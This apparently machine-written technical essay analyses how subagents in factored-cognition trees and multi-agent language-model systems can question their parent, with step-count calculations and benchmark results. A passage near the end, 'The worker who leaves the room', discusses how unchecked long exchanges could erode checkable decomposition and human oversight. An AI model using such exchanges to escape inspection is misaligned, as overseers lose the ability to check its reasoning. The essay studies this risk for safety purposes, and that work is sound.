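The loop ends at turn 6, after four extra steps. The root still has four steps for replying to its other children and one for combining the answers, and the heat-pump branch returns its 156 unused steps. Without the cap, the root could have used all six of its replies on the heat-pump child, leaving none for the other two. If the root needed the purchase price, the 53 steps from turn 6 onwards are mostly wasted, but the root can detect the wrong figure from the stated assumption.

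## Is it still a tree once messages run both ways?

If a line joins each parent to the children it created, the drawing is still a tree. This call tree records only who posed which subquestion, so it looks the same whatever the root and the heat-pump child write to each other afterwards. An upward question creates no workspace and gives no workspace a second parent. (If the parent poses a fresh subcall in order to reply, the tree gains a branch but remains a tree.)

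The dependency graph looks different. It has an arrow from each workspace to every workspace whose contents affected its own. A child's work always depends on its parent, which wrote the question, but in a one-way tree the parent finishes writing that question before the child starts. With a return channel, the heat-pump child's figure may depend on a period that the root chose only after the child asked about radiators. Each workspace then depends on something the other wrote after the child started.

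Dependencies can also cross between branches without forming a cycle. In *HTN-Orchestrate*, the orchestrator of each bottom-level subtask receives the original task, descriptions of relevant ancestors and summaries of prerequisite results. A subtask about gas bills could use a finished result about insulation. But this context doesn't change while the orchestrator works, so information passes only from finished subtasks to new ones.

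### Turning a cycle into a history

Ought's versioned agents remove the cycle by treating each state of a workspace as a separate object. The exchange about the heat pump would leave these versions:

| Version | What the worker does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Root 1 | Poses three subquestions | The household's question |
| Heat pump 1 | Asks "Over how many years?" | Root 1 |
| Root 2 | Replies "15 years" | Root 1, heat pump 1 |
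| Heat pump 2 | Splits its question | Heat pump 1, root 2 |
| Heat pump 3 | Answers "£27,000" | Heat pump 2, its own children's answers |
| Root 3 | Combines the answers | Root 2, heat pump 3, the other two children's answers |

Each version depends only on earlier ones, so the dependencies can't form a cycle. But versioning doesn't shorten the exchange, and a clarification loop becomes an ever longer list of versions.

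Each turn adds a version. The idealised tree ends up with 161 versions without questions, 401 if every child asks its parent one question, and 1,013 if every question goes to the root. The space they take depends on how the system stores them. Suppose again that the root's workspace starts with 1,000 tokens and that each exchange adds 200. After 120 exchanges, storing a complete copy of every version would take about 1.57 million tokens, while storing only the original text and the additions would take 25,000. If workers can edit and delete, the system also has to store what they remove.

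*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested two systems that return to earlier versions of their work while writing programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness. One branches from partial proofs. The other branches from the complete contexts of subagents, so a parent can resume an earlier subagent instead of starting a new one. The second system solved a wider range of moderately difficult problems than a single agent and used fewer tokens. This suggests that stored contexts can save more tokens than they add, although the parent decided when to resume a subagent and the test did not involve subagents sending questions to their parent.

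### When can another parent use the answer?

Vaniver commented on paulfchristiano's post that a tree of Hughs might prove the same lemma thousands of times because many branches need it. A system could avoid this by storing the first proof and looking it up by the lemma's text, which works because a lemma means the same thing in every branch.

Storing an answer under the question alone doesn't work for "What would the heat pump cost?" once the answer depends on a dialogue, because another parent may use the same words and need a different cost. Storing it under the question and the whole dialogue is safe, but "The total over 15 years" and "The 15-year total" would then count as different dialogues. Suppose a hundred parents ask the question and each needs one of three readings. If the child lists the readings and each parent picks one, the work takes 260 new turns: one to ask, 100 to reply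 and 53 for each reading. If the parents all word their replies differently, each reply could need its own 53 turns, for a total of 5,401, unless the workers further down happen to pose identical subquestions.

Alternatively, the child could rewrite its question after the dialogue and store the answer under "What would the heat pump cost to buy, install and run over 15 years?" Like the lemma, this question can stand alone. But the rewrite has to include everything in the dialogue that affected the answer, and a worker could easily leave out a passing remark about a cheap night tariff.

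Pointers offer another way to reuse work. Ought observes that if a worker acts without opening a pointer, the system can reuse her action for any value behind it. The root could send the period as a closed pointer, and the child could plan to add £1,000 per year to the £12,000 purchase price. The same plan would give £22,000 for 10 years and £27,000 for 15. But if the child has to ask whether to report the purchase price or the running cost, it must read the reply before it can plan anything.

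### Helping a parent without disturbing its other children

Ought instructs each worker to return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated it. This instruction relies on workers not altering existing data. Ought argues that the intended behaviour would be less clear if a change could affect distant parts of the tree without passing through the parent. The heat-pump child, for example, could hardly judge what is helpful to workspaces it has never seen.

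A question to the parent doesn't cause this problem. If the child asks about radiators and the root decides to include them, the root may also have to change its question about government grants. But the root can see both questions and is responsible for both. The child only has to judge whether asking helps the root. The root's plan may have changed since it posed the subquestion, so "the agent that instantiated you" has to mean the current version of the root.

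Pointers that bypass the parent can leave it working from an outdated plan. With a pointer to the root, a leaf that is pricing radiator valves could prompt the root to change the period of the whole comparison while the leaf's parent kept planning for the old one. If all 120 questions need the root's reply, relaying them through the workspaces in between takes 612 more steps than sending them directly, but each of those workspaces receives the reply. The root could instead answer the leaf directly and send copies to the workspaces in between. If each workspace took one step to read its copy, the total would be 707 steps, compared with 1,013 for relaying.

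### When the question changes after the answers

Suppose the gas-bill and grants children have both finished when the heat-pump child asks whether to include new radiators. The root includes them and lengthens the comparison from ten years to 15. The gas figure now covers the wrong period, and the grant may also be different. Each finished subtree used 53 steps, so the change could mean redoing up to 106 steps, about two-thirds of the work in a tree without questions. The same change by a parent could mean redoing up to 34 steps on level 1, ten on level 2 and two on level 3.

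Asking earlier reduces the loss. The root could have all three children read their questions and ask about anything unclear before any of them started work. That would resolve the uncertainty about the period, but not about the radiators, because the child learns about those only from the installers' quotations.

A parent that can't intervene until a subagent finishes will usually be too late. Feng and colleagues prove a limit on how often it can be in time, assuming a mismatch is equally likely to arise at any point in the subagent's work. If the subagent needs at least H steps and the parent must intervene within δ steps of the mismatch, the parent succeeds with probability at most δ/H. With 30 steps of work and three steps to intervene, that is at most one in ten. A return channel improves on this limit only if the subagent notices the mismatch.

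Some of the 106 steps may still be useful. In Ought's persistent workspaces, the system marks the parent's workspace as stale when a worker changes an answer, and the child's when a worker changes the text of a subquestion. If an answer stays the same, the system doesn't mark the parent, so the revision can stop before it reaches the rest of the tree.

The cost of bringing the two finished branches up to date then depends on how far down the change reaches:

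| What has to change in each of the two branches | Steps for both branches |
|---|---|
| Only the top workspace, where a worker adjusts the old figure | 2 |
| One workspace on each level, down to a single leaf | 14 |
| Every workspace | 106 |

Updating the gas bills could take the least work. If the workspace records what the household pays each year, a worker can multiply that by 15 instead of 10 without reopening any of the subcalls below it.

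The figure of 106 assumes that a parent waits until all its stale children are up to date. If the system instead reopened a parent each time any answer below it changed, each of the 27 leaves in a branch could trigger new turns on the three levels above it, and updating both branches would take up to 242 steps. A worker can't choose the best order because she sees only one workspace, so Ought leaves the choice to an algorithm. It suggests that looping over all the workspaces may be good enough if all that matters is that the answers eventually become good, but acknowledges that the order could greatly affect efficiency.

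Dialogues are harder to update than answers, which helps explain why Ought left them out of its practical system. If the root changes its reply from 10 years to 15, every later message between root and child may depend on the old reply. The system could return to the version of the child that asked the question and send it the new reply, but this would discard everything the child had done since. Feng and colleagues instead number the configurations that a subagent receives during one delegation and add each update to the subagent's history. The subagent keeps its work, and its history shows that the goal has changed, but it must itself identify which earlier results no longer apply.

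### Learning a conversation

In iterated amplification without dialogue, the model has to learn to answer questions. With a return channel, the model also has to learn when to ask, what to ask and how to continue after the reply when it acts as the child. When it acts as the parent, it has to answer questions about its plan without losing track of it.

Letting subcalls ask questions makes the situations a model must learn to handle more varied. If a child can ask two questions and each has three possible replies, a single subquestion can lead to 13 states of the dialogue: one before any reply, three after the first and nine after the second. The model also has to learn which questions are worth asking, and this may not become clear until the parent uses the answer. A model trained to imitate people could learn to ask what a person would need to ask, even when it already has the information.

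Feng and colleagues use the subagents' requests to train the parent agent, or orchestrator. When a subagent asks for a change, the model judges whether the orchestrator's earlier decision caused the problem. The orchestrator may be at fault for an unclear subgoal, but not for a user changing the task halfway through. If it was at fault, the model writes advice on how it could have delegated better. The same model then acts as a teacher with that advice in its prompt, and training moves the orchestrator, which doesn't see the advice, towards the teacher's choices. The method also uses the final reward for the whole task.

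In the heat-pump example, the root would learn to ask for the cost over 15 years from the start. Successful training should therefore reduce questions caused by poor wording and leave mostly those the parent couldn't have anticipated, such as whether to include the radiators. The same model makes and judges the orchestrator's decision, so it may overlook the same ambiguity twice. The method doesn't train subagents to ask better questions. For that, Feng and colleagues rely on the prompt, where they instruct a subagent to consider asking when it can't resolve an obstacle itself.

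### The worker who leaves the room

One objection to factored cognition is that isolated workers can't contribute what they alone have noticed. On this view, human thought is like a collection of small routines that stay inactive until they recognise something. Someone at a team meeting may likewise say nothing until she hears a colleague propose an idea she tried last week without success. In a decomposition tree, she would have reported and left before her colleague spoke.

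Allowing upward questions only partly resolves this objection. The heat-pump child can ask about the radiators while it is still working. But suppose the grants child finds that the grant requires larger radiators, reports only the grant amount, and finishes. If the root later decides to keep the old radiators, the only child that knew about the requirement never learns of the decision, so it has no reason to ask.

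Persistent workspaces don't necessarily help. If the root edits only the heat-pump question, nothing prompts the system to mark the grants workspace as stale. Even if it did, a new worker opening that workspace would know about the condition only if her predecessor had written it down. To work more like the meeting, the root could show every change of plan to all the workspaces below it. In the idealised tree, that would take 120 steps per change, if reading it took one step in each workspace. Showing the change only to the root's three children would take three steps and would catch this conflict, provided the condition was in the grants child's notes.

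Isolation is meant to keep contributions small enough to check. A person checking a workspace on level 1 of the one-way tree reads eight texts: its question, its three subquestions, their answers and its own answer. If that workspace and its three children each ask one question, she has eight more texts to read, four questions and four replies. She may also need to read the root's plan, because a reply such as "15 years" makes sense only with it.

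Rafael Harth fears that the follow-up messages in strong HCH, which allow longer relationships between workers, could do away with decomposition. He argues that once the model a human consults is more capable than she is, she may do best by repeatedly asking the same copy to make more progress on the original question. She would then not need to divide the question.

The effect on iterated amplification would be more serious than one missing split. Only the human at the top divides questions openly. The model below her divides them, if at all, because it has learned to imitate earlier combinations of a human and a model. If the human stops dividing questions, later models have no decomposition to imitate. Harth says this leaves one model overseeing its successor, with much more time to think than the successor has. He accepts that this might also work, and that one could tell the human to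 keep dividing questions, but he thinks that restriction would sacrifice capability for security.

Some evidence suggests the temptation is real. In Yao's tests, the single agent kept its advantage on the hardest problems, where uninterrupted work mattered most. But Yao used Lean, a language in which a computer can check a finished proof no matter how the agent arrived at it. Nobody can check the advice on a boiler that way, so losing the small steps would matter more there.

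Repeated consultation can also be spread across many workers instead of becoming one long private train of thought. Ought's persistent workspaces can receive an unlimited series of small improvements, each of which can come from a different worker who sees only a limited part of the text. This divides the work over time instead of between subquestions, and other people can still inspect each contribution. The limits on each worker's memory and view prevent long private reasoning, so that protection is lost if the system lets one model keep its entire history and send back only a conclusion.

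Harth's objection applies less to upward questions than to strong HCH, because the parent only has to be able to reply to a child's question, not to send it new requests without being asked. A child could get round this limit by ending every turn with "Shall I carry on?" Without a cap on questions, the root could hand the whole boiler question to one such child and use all 161 steps on the exchange, with 81 turns at the root and 80 at the child. At 15 minutes per turn, the household would wait 40 hours and 15 minutes instead of two hours and 15 minutes.

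## When is asking cheaper than guessing, giving up or answering every reading?

Instead of questioning its parent, the heat-pump child could pick one of the three costs and continue, work out all three, hand the question back in place of an answer, or look for the missing fact in the root's notes. The root could also have told it more at the start. Which of these takes the fewest steps depends mostly on how much work lies below the child.

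### The break-even rule

Suppose the child guesses and is wrong with probability p. If its parent detects the error, the child's subtree has to repeat its S steps, so guessing adds pS steps on average. Asking adds two, one for the parent's reply and one for the child's extra turn, so it takes fewer steps than guessing when pS is more than 2.

The heat-pump child has a subtree of 53 steps, so it should ask if its guess has more than a 3.8 per cent chance of being wrong. The threshold is 11.8 per cent for a child on level 2 and 40 per cent on level 3. A leaf can waste only one step, so it never saves steps by asking. (If the count includes the turn in which the parent sends a correction, the thresholds fall to 3.7, 11.1 and 33.3 per cent, and a leaf breaks even only when its guess is certain to be wrong.)

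This is a special case of a general rule that *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models that can question a user. The model estimates how well it would do if it acted now and how well it would do after hearing the answer. It asks the question if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In the tree, asking saves an expected pS steps and takes two.

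No single confidence threshold for asking suits the whole tree, though a fixed one would be simpler. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a child that was 95 per cent sure on level 1 would not ask when it should, and one that was 80 per cent sure on level 3 would ask when it should guess. Dong and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with two guessing tasks, one about animals and one about medical diagnoses. Each question carried the same penalty in both tasks, but a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. Their rule kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped.

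The rule depends on the accuracy of the model's estimates. In one set of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat the best alternative by up to 1.36 points when the penalty per question was low, but lost to it at the two highest penalties. At the highest, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored zero. With accurate estimates, the rule should not do worse on average than asking nothing, so the model presumably overestimated the value of its questions. A heat-pump child would have to distinguish a 3 per cent chance of error from a 5 per cent chance, which is difficult for any worker.

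### When the assumptions fail

The break-even rule assumes that the parent knows the answer, that the child asks before it starts work, and that someone notices a wrong guess. The thresholds change when any of these is false:

| Level of the child | Parent knows the answer | Only the root knows | Parent's reply is wrong one time in ten | Nobody notices a wrong guess, and it wastes all 161 steps |
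|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 23.5% | 21.8% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 40% | Never ask | 50% | 1.2% |
| 4 (leaves) | Never ask | Never ask | Never ask | 1.2% |

In the second column of thresholds, a question from level k takes 2k steps, so a level-3 child would use six steps to protect five. The next column covers the case where the parent's worker, like Carol, never knew what her predecessor intended. If her replies are wrong with probability e, and a wrong reply wastes as much work as a wrong guess, the child should ask only when p is above e + 2/S.

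A fallible reply can still be a better guide than a long history. In *CAPTURE* (2026), which concerns assistants that remember a user's preferences, the reply is better if its error rate is below the lowest achievable from the history alone. Using both can be better still.

The last column matters most. A wrong guess that nobody notices adds no steps, because nobody repeats the work, but it leaves the household with an answer it can't use. If that wastes the whole tree, a leaf has as much reason to ask as the heat-pump child. Not every leaf's mistake would spoil the final answer, though. If one in ten did, the leaf's threshold would be about 12 per cent. On the other hand, counting a mistake as 161 steps may understate the harm when it leads someone to spend £12,000.

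Stating the assumption, as in a forced final turn, takes no extra steps and makes a wrong guess easier to notice.

Guessing becomes more attractive when corrections take little work. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that includes the value of later corrections when it compares asking with acting. It often rated asking as no better than answering and letting the user object. In tests with a small Llama model, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could object. A language model played the user, and a correction took little more than another message and another answer. A leaf is in a similar position, but a correction to the heat-pump child takes 53 steps.

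More thinking didn't lead ordinary reasoning models to ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini asked for very few clarifications when its reasoning effort was set above low. It seems to have used the extra effort to work on its answer instead.

The thresholds also change if the household cares more about waiting than about steps. Repeating the heat-pump subtree takes 53 steps, but many run in parallel, and the longest chain has only seven. A question always delays the child by two steps, while a wrong guess delays it by seven, so asking saves time only if p is above 29 per cent. The threshold is 40 per cent on level 2 and 67 per cent on level 3.

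### Asking late

A child that learns about the radiators after 40 of its 53 steps has less to gain from asking. If those 40 steps are useful under either reading, a wrong guess wastes at most 13, and the threshold for asking rises to 15.4 per cent. If they depended on a wrong reading that the child hadn't recognised, they are already lost, and a reply can save only the remaining 13.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly a reply loses its value. They took 84 underspecified tasks from an existing collection and supplied the missing information when the agent was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the way through the number of actions a fully informed agent would need. On one set of short tool-use tasks, the missing information sometimes concerned the goal. The share of those tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts was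 as follows:

| When the agent learned the goal | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At the start | 80% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

The heat-pump child's question is also about the goal, and 10 per cent of its 53 steps is about five. Information about which data to use kept some value for longer, until roughly halfway through.

The decline was much weaker in code repair, where agents that learned the goal 90 per cent of the way through still solved 71 per cent of tasks, compared with 46 per cent if they never learned it. This contradicts the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The samples were small, with 18 combinations of task and model for tool use and 21 for code repair, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

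When models could choose when to ask, they asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 office-task sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through a session, and Claude asked its first halfway through. In the heat-pump subtree, 43 per cent would be about 23 steps in, but a reply about the goal was most useful in the first five steps.

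### Answering every reading

A child that answers m readings separately adds (m − 1)S steps, where S is the number of steps it takes to answer one reading. A leaf with two readings adds one step, compared with two for asking, and a leaf with three readings adds two, the same as asking. If only the root could reply, a question would take eight steps, so a leaf could answer up to eight readings with fewer added steps than asking. The heat-pump child, however, would add 106 steps to answer all three of its readings from scratch.

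When workers answer every reading of an ambiguous question, the number of versions multiplies at each level of the tree. Suppose every question below the root has two readings, and every worker answers both and splits each into three subquestions. Over four levels, the doubling produces 16 versions of every leaf, and the tree grows from 161 steps to 1,814. With three readings per question, it grows to 8,201. If every child asked its parent which reading was meant, the tree would take 401 steps however many readings each question had.

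These figures assume that the readings share no work, which isn't true of heat pumps. Once the child knows that the machine costs £12,000 to install and £1,000 a year to run, it can report both figures and the 15-year total of £27,000 without taking an extra step. It can also return a formula, "£12,000 plus £1,000 for each year", and leave the root to choose the period. But with two readings on level 1, answering both takes less work than asking only if they share more than 96 per cent of their work. Prices with and without new radiators may need separate quotations and so share much less than that.

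Language models can learn to produce such conditional answers. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to list the readings of a request with an answer to each. Training rewarded the model for covering all the valid answers to ambiguous requests and penalised it for adding unintended alternatives to clear ones. Ambiguous questions in the two main datasets had 2.2 and 2.3 valid answers on average. Saparina and Lapata set a maximum of five and suggest that clarification may be better beyond that. With 2.3 readings, answering all of them would add an average of 1.3 steps at a leaf but 69 at a level-1 child, so limiting the number of readings would not be enough to prevent many extra steps at the upper levels.

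The parent also has to know when to use each answer. The prompt in *CondAmbigQA* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, requires each reading to have its own preconditions, separate from its detailed answer. The parent still has to match these conditions across its children. If the root's three children each returned three conditional answers, there would be 27 combinations, many of which would compare costs over different periods.

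The child can avoid most of the work by listing the readings without answering them. According to *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), methods that detect ambiguity this way used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens than methods that first generate answers, and detected it about as well or better. Ought also mentions lazy evaluation, which delays a subtask until its result is needed. Using Ought's pointers this way, the child could return three readings, each with a pointer to an answer that hasn't been worked out yet, and the root would open only the one it needed. That adds two turns, one for the list and one for the root's choice, the same number as asking a question.

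People seem to make a similar trade-off. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender which drinks there are. When the customer's taste was uncertain, participants were more likely to give the whole list if it was short, and more likely to ask what the customer wanted if it was long. When they could tell what the customer probably preferred, they tended to mention only those drinks from a long list.

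In a second experiment, with 118 participants, requests for clarification became more likely when there was any uncertainty, but no more likely with three possible actions than with two. They rose slightly when a mistake would have worse consequences. A bartender already knows the drinks, so she only has to say more to give a longer answer. A leaf is in much the same position, but a worker higher up has to run a new subtree for each item on the list.

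### Returning the question, or giving up

A subcall that has no channel for sending questions up can still return its question as its answer. That takes one turn, and the root uses a second to send a clearer subquestion, so the exchange takes two turns, the same as an upward question.

If the first child has already done 30 steps when it stops to ask, and the new child starts again, asking the question adds 32 steps instead of two. To avoid this, the first child can return a pointer to its workspace along with the question. The root then asks a new subquestion, "Continue the work behind this pointer; I need the total over 15 years," and the new child opens the old workspace and does the remaining 23 steps.

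Ordinary recursion with pointers can therefore imitate an upward question. Every message is still either a subquestion or an answer, and the new child is on the same level as the old one. However, the parent's subquestion limit has to allow for the second call, and the child has to take into account that another child may soon take over its notes.

The imitation is less convenient over several levels. A leaf's question to the root still adds eight steps, but every workspace in between has to end its own subcall to pass the question up, then start again to pass the answer down. If a level-1 workspace has two other children still running, it has to wait for them, abandon them, or return pointers to their unfinished answers. With an upward question, it could leave them running.

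Several language-model systems already have the parts needed to send questions back up the tree. In *RobotUse* (2026), a subagent returns control to the main agent when it has reached its subgoal or can't make progress unless the main agent reconsiders that subgoal or its constraints. The subagent sends its reason for returning control, the current image and any unresolved issues. The main agent therefore receives the question and a summary of the work, while the detailed history stays with the subagent.

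In Yao's system, a parent can resume an earlier subagent, so that history remains available to the parent. Each subagent starts with up to ten turns and gets a new allowance when the parent resumes it, within a total of 50 model calls. The orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* give priority to resuming a subagent that already has the relevant context. A resumed subagent keeps the same identifier, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, so the identifier could serve as the pointer.

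Giving up, which Vaniver allows in the comments on paulfchristiano's post, is a less informative version of asking. The heat-pump child could report failure in one step, but the root would then have to work out what had gone wrong. Naming the three readings takes no more work than reporting failure, so a child should give up without a question only when it can't say what it is missing. Giving up loses little if the root no longer needs the figure, for example because another child has found that the building's rules forbid heat pumps.

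### Reading the ancestors' workspaces

The missing fact may already be in the parent's notes. Ought proposes a command called "reflect", which turns the tree of workspaces into data that a worker can pass to a subcall for inspection. Its main purpose is to find failures that no single worker can see. If the data includes the ancestors' workspaces, a child can also use it to find out what its parent needs, such as the unit of measurement in Ought's example.

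If one worker can find the answer in one turn, reading takes two steps, one for the search and one for the child's extra turn. If the search fails, asking the parent adds two more. Reading first therefore never takes fewer steps than asking a parent that has the answer, but a successful search avoids interrupting the parent and leaves its reserve untouched.

Reading first can save steps when the answer is further up the tree. If the answer is k levels above the child, asking takes 2k steps, while reading first takes an average of 2 + 2k(1 − r), where r is the chance that the search succeeds. Reading first therefore takes fewer steps if r is more than 1/k. When only the root has the answer, r must exceed 50 per cent for a child on level 2 and 33 per cent for one on level 3. For a leaf, the threshold would be 25 per cent, but the four-level depth limit prevents it from opening a subcall to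 do the reading.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse a similar choice for agents that can search past records or question a person whom they all share. Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there at all. If the records contain it with probability r, and each search finds a recorded answer with probability f, the chance of success after k failures is

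r × f × (1 − f)^k / (1 − r + r × (1 − f)^k).

With r = 0.6 and f = 0.5, the chance that a search finds the answer falls from 30 per cent on the first search to 21, 14, 8, 4 and 2 per cent on the next five. In one example, an agent that is already waiting for a reply saves three units of cost if it finds the answer itself, and each search costs 0.1. It should keep searching while the chance is above 3.3 per cent, so it should stop after five failures. An agent that hasn't asked yet should ask at once if an interruption costs 1.5 units or less, but search three times first if it costs eight.

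Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can have more reason to ask right away when it has other work to do. An agent with nothing else to do may do better to search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent with useful work would have to put that work off to search, but can continue it while the person prepares a reply. With one extra unit of work in their example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The heat-pump child could similarly ask for the period at once and collect installation prices while it waits, since it needs those for two of the three readings. It could also withdraw its question if it found the period in the root's notes before the reply came.

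If several children are waiting, the parent has to choose an order. Wang and colleagues show that no score based on each question alone always gives the best order. In their example, a person answers questions from two agents. The more urgent agent will probably find its answer in the records, and the less urgent one probably won't. She should answer the urgent agent first. But if a third agent joins that can get its answer only from her, she should start with the less urgent one, because the urgent agent will probably find its answer in the records and leave her free for the third.

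Their model assumes that every answer is correct and that someone has estimated the chances of success. It also assumes that the missing fact already exists somewhere, but in a decomposition tree, perhaps nobody has chosen a period yet. One reader might then infer 15 years from the other subquestions, while another, working for the gas-bill child, infers ten. A reply from the root would give both readers the same period.

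Ought accepts that reading can replace communication only if workers' private thoughts matter little compared with what they write down. It also doubts that a tree could inspect itself well. Nobody can see more than a small part of a large computation, so understanding it may be as hard as the problems the tree was meant to solve. A tree should be able to handle one missing period in a parent's notes, but perhaps not a decision that depends on hundreds of workspaces.

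### Fuller briefs

The parent can also try to answer questions in advance by writing fuller briefs. If writing them for all three children takes one extra turn, the 40 parents in the idealised tree use 40 extra steps. Each question prevented saves two steps, so the briefs save steps overall only if they prevent more than 20 of the 120 possible questions. If only one child in ten would have asked, the questions would have taken 24 steps, fewer than the 40 the briefs take.

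A fuller brief adds tokens for every child, whether or not it needs the help. If each workspace starts with 1,000 tokens and a fuller brief adds 200, the workers below the root read an extra 31,800 tokens over their 159 turns. An upward question adds two turns, or about 2,000 tokens excluding the messages themselves, so the fuller briefs add as much reading as about 16 questions.

Current systems vary widely in how much context they give a subagent. In *Hermes* (2026), a subagent sees only the task its parent gave it, never the original problem or the parent's history. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes forks, subagents that inherit the parent's whole context. If every child in the idealised tree were a fork, a leaf would begin with the text of four ancestors as well as its own. The calls in the tree would read about 689,000 tokens in total, compared with 161,000 without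 inheritance and 401,000 if every child asked its parent a question. A fork's broader context also makes its contribution harder to check.

For ordinary subagents, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends a brief that states the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the return format, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The last instruction helps when the subagent runs into something the parent hadn't thought of.

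The table compares the extra steps for a child whose task has two readings that share no work. It assumes the parent has the answer and the child sends its question before starting work. Here p is the chance of a wrong guess.

| Level | Guess, and redo the work if wrong | Ask, or return the question | Answer both readings | Read the parent's notes, then ask if necessary | Child's share of a fuller brief | Best choice if the parent would notice a mistake | Best choice if a mistake would go unnoticed and waste the whole tree |
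|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53p | 2 | 53 | 2 to 4 | ⅓ | Ask if p is above 3.8% | Ask if p is above 1.2% |
| 2 | 17p | 2 | 17 | 2 to 4 | ⅓ | Ask if p is above 11.8% | Ask if p is above 1.2% |
| 3 | 5p | 2 | 5 | 2 to 4 | ⅓ | Ask if p is above 40% | Ask if p is above 1.2% |
| 4 (leaves) | p | 2 | 1 | Not possible within the depth limit | ⅓ | Guess | Answer both if p is above 0.6% |

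## What have tests on language-model systems shown?

The costs in the idealised tree are calculated rather than measured. The most direct measurements of upward questions come from POrchestra, which Feng and colleagues built to let a subagent pause and question its orchestrator.

A POrchestra subagent has the tools for its task and three other commands that return control to the orchestrator. It can submit a result, stop because its approach has failed, or request a revision. A revision can change the task, the background information, the tools or the budget. Each message contains the current status, the request, and evidence copied from the subagent's tools. The heat-pump child could report that it has both the installation price and the running cost, ask which one the root needs, and attach the quotation that mentions new radiators.

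One recorded run closely resembles the heat-pump problem. A user wanted to save every loft apartment in the postal code with the least property crime. The orchestrator had already collected the crime rates for 18 postal codes, and it sent a subagent to check the other 12 and find the lowest of all 30. But it did not pass on the first 18 rates. The subagent found that the lowest of its 12 was 12.17, but it couldn't determine whether this was the overall minimum, so it requested the missing rates. One of them was 3.44, so an answer based only on the subagent's own results would have been wrong. With all 30 rates, the same subagent found the right postal code and completed the task.

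### Results on three benchmarks

Feng and colleagues tested POrchestra on 165 research questions from GAIA, 128 scenarios from GAIA2 and 100 software problems from SWE-Bench Verified. GAIA2 simulates applications such as email and calendars, and new messages can arrive while an agent is working. Gemini 3 Flash was the orchestrator in every test, and the subagents ran on each of three models in turn.

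The comparison covered seven other systems. ReAct and Mini-SWE are single agents. Skill-MAS and AutoAgents set their teams and plans before work begins. AOrchestra and Orchestra-o1 can change their plans when a subagent returns, and MAS² can change its plan when a predefined condition occurs, such as an error. None of the seven lets a subagent ask for changes while it is working.

| Model running the subagents | GAIA: POrchestra and best alternative | GAIA2: POrchestra and best alternative | SWE-Bench: POrchestra and best alternative |
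|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5%, 63.6% (ReAct) | 47.7%, 39.8% (AOrchestra) | 71%, 70% (Mini-SWE) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.2%, 76.4% (AOrchestra) | 53.9%, 46.9% (ReAct) | 77%, 76% (AOrchestra) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.6%, 75.2% (AOrchestra) | 55.5%, 44.5% (ReAct) | 79%, 78% (MAS²) |

POrchestra came first in all nine comparisons, but it led by just one problem out of 100 in each software comparison. The biggest gap was on GAIA2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where POrchestra completed 71 scenarios, ReAct completed 57, and POrchestra cost 36 per cent less per task. If the two scores came from independent samples, a 95 per cent interval for the 11-percentage-point gap would run from about −1 to 23 points. Both systems attempted the same scenarios, so a scenario-by-scenario comparison might be more precise.

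The systems in that comparison also used different models. ReAct used DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone, while POrchestra had Gemini 3 Flash as its orchestrator, so some of the gain may come from the second model rather than the return channel. When both systems used only Gemini 3 Flash, POrchestra led by seven points, or nine scenarios.

Feng and colleagues attribute the lower cost partly to dividing the work and partly to the channel. GAIA2 has 101 tools, and a single agent has to keep all their descriptions in context, along with everything the applications return. A subagent receives only the tools for its own task and starts with a short history. The researchers say the channel helps because a subagent that gets a correction early wastes fewer steps.

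### Separating the channel from the team

The four categories of GAIA2 help to distinguish the effect of delegation from the effect of asking. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Category | ReAct, a single agent | AOrchestra, delegation without questions | POrchestra, delegation with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution: following instructions with many steps | 37.5% | 53.1% | 59.4% |
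| Search: combining information from several applications | 75.0% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Adaptability: responding to changes during the task | 37.5% | 24.1% | 46.9% |
| Time: acting within deadlines | 28.1% | 15.6% | 28.1% |
| All scenarios | 44.5% | 43.0% | 55.5% |

AOrchestra did better than the single agent on execution and search but worse when the task changed or had a deadline. Its subagents kept working on their original assignments, and the main agent could respond only after they returned. POrchestra kept the advantage in the first two categories and avoided the loss in the other two. POrchestra's largest gain over ReAct was in execution, but AOrchestra achieved most of that gain without a return channel. The best evidence for upward questions is therefore the 23-point difference between POrchestra and AOrchestra on adaptability. The comparison is imperfect because each category has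 only 32 scenarios and the two systems have different prompts.

In a more controlled test, Feng and colleagues withdrew a tool at random while a subagent was using POrchestra's usual framework. They varied only what triggered the orchestrator. In one version, the subagent asked for help. In another, the orchestrator acted when the subagent finished or hit an error. In the polling versions, it reviewed the work every 5, 10 or 20 steps, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

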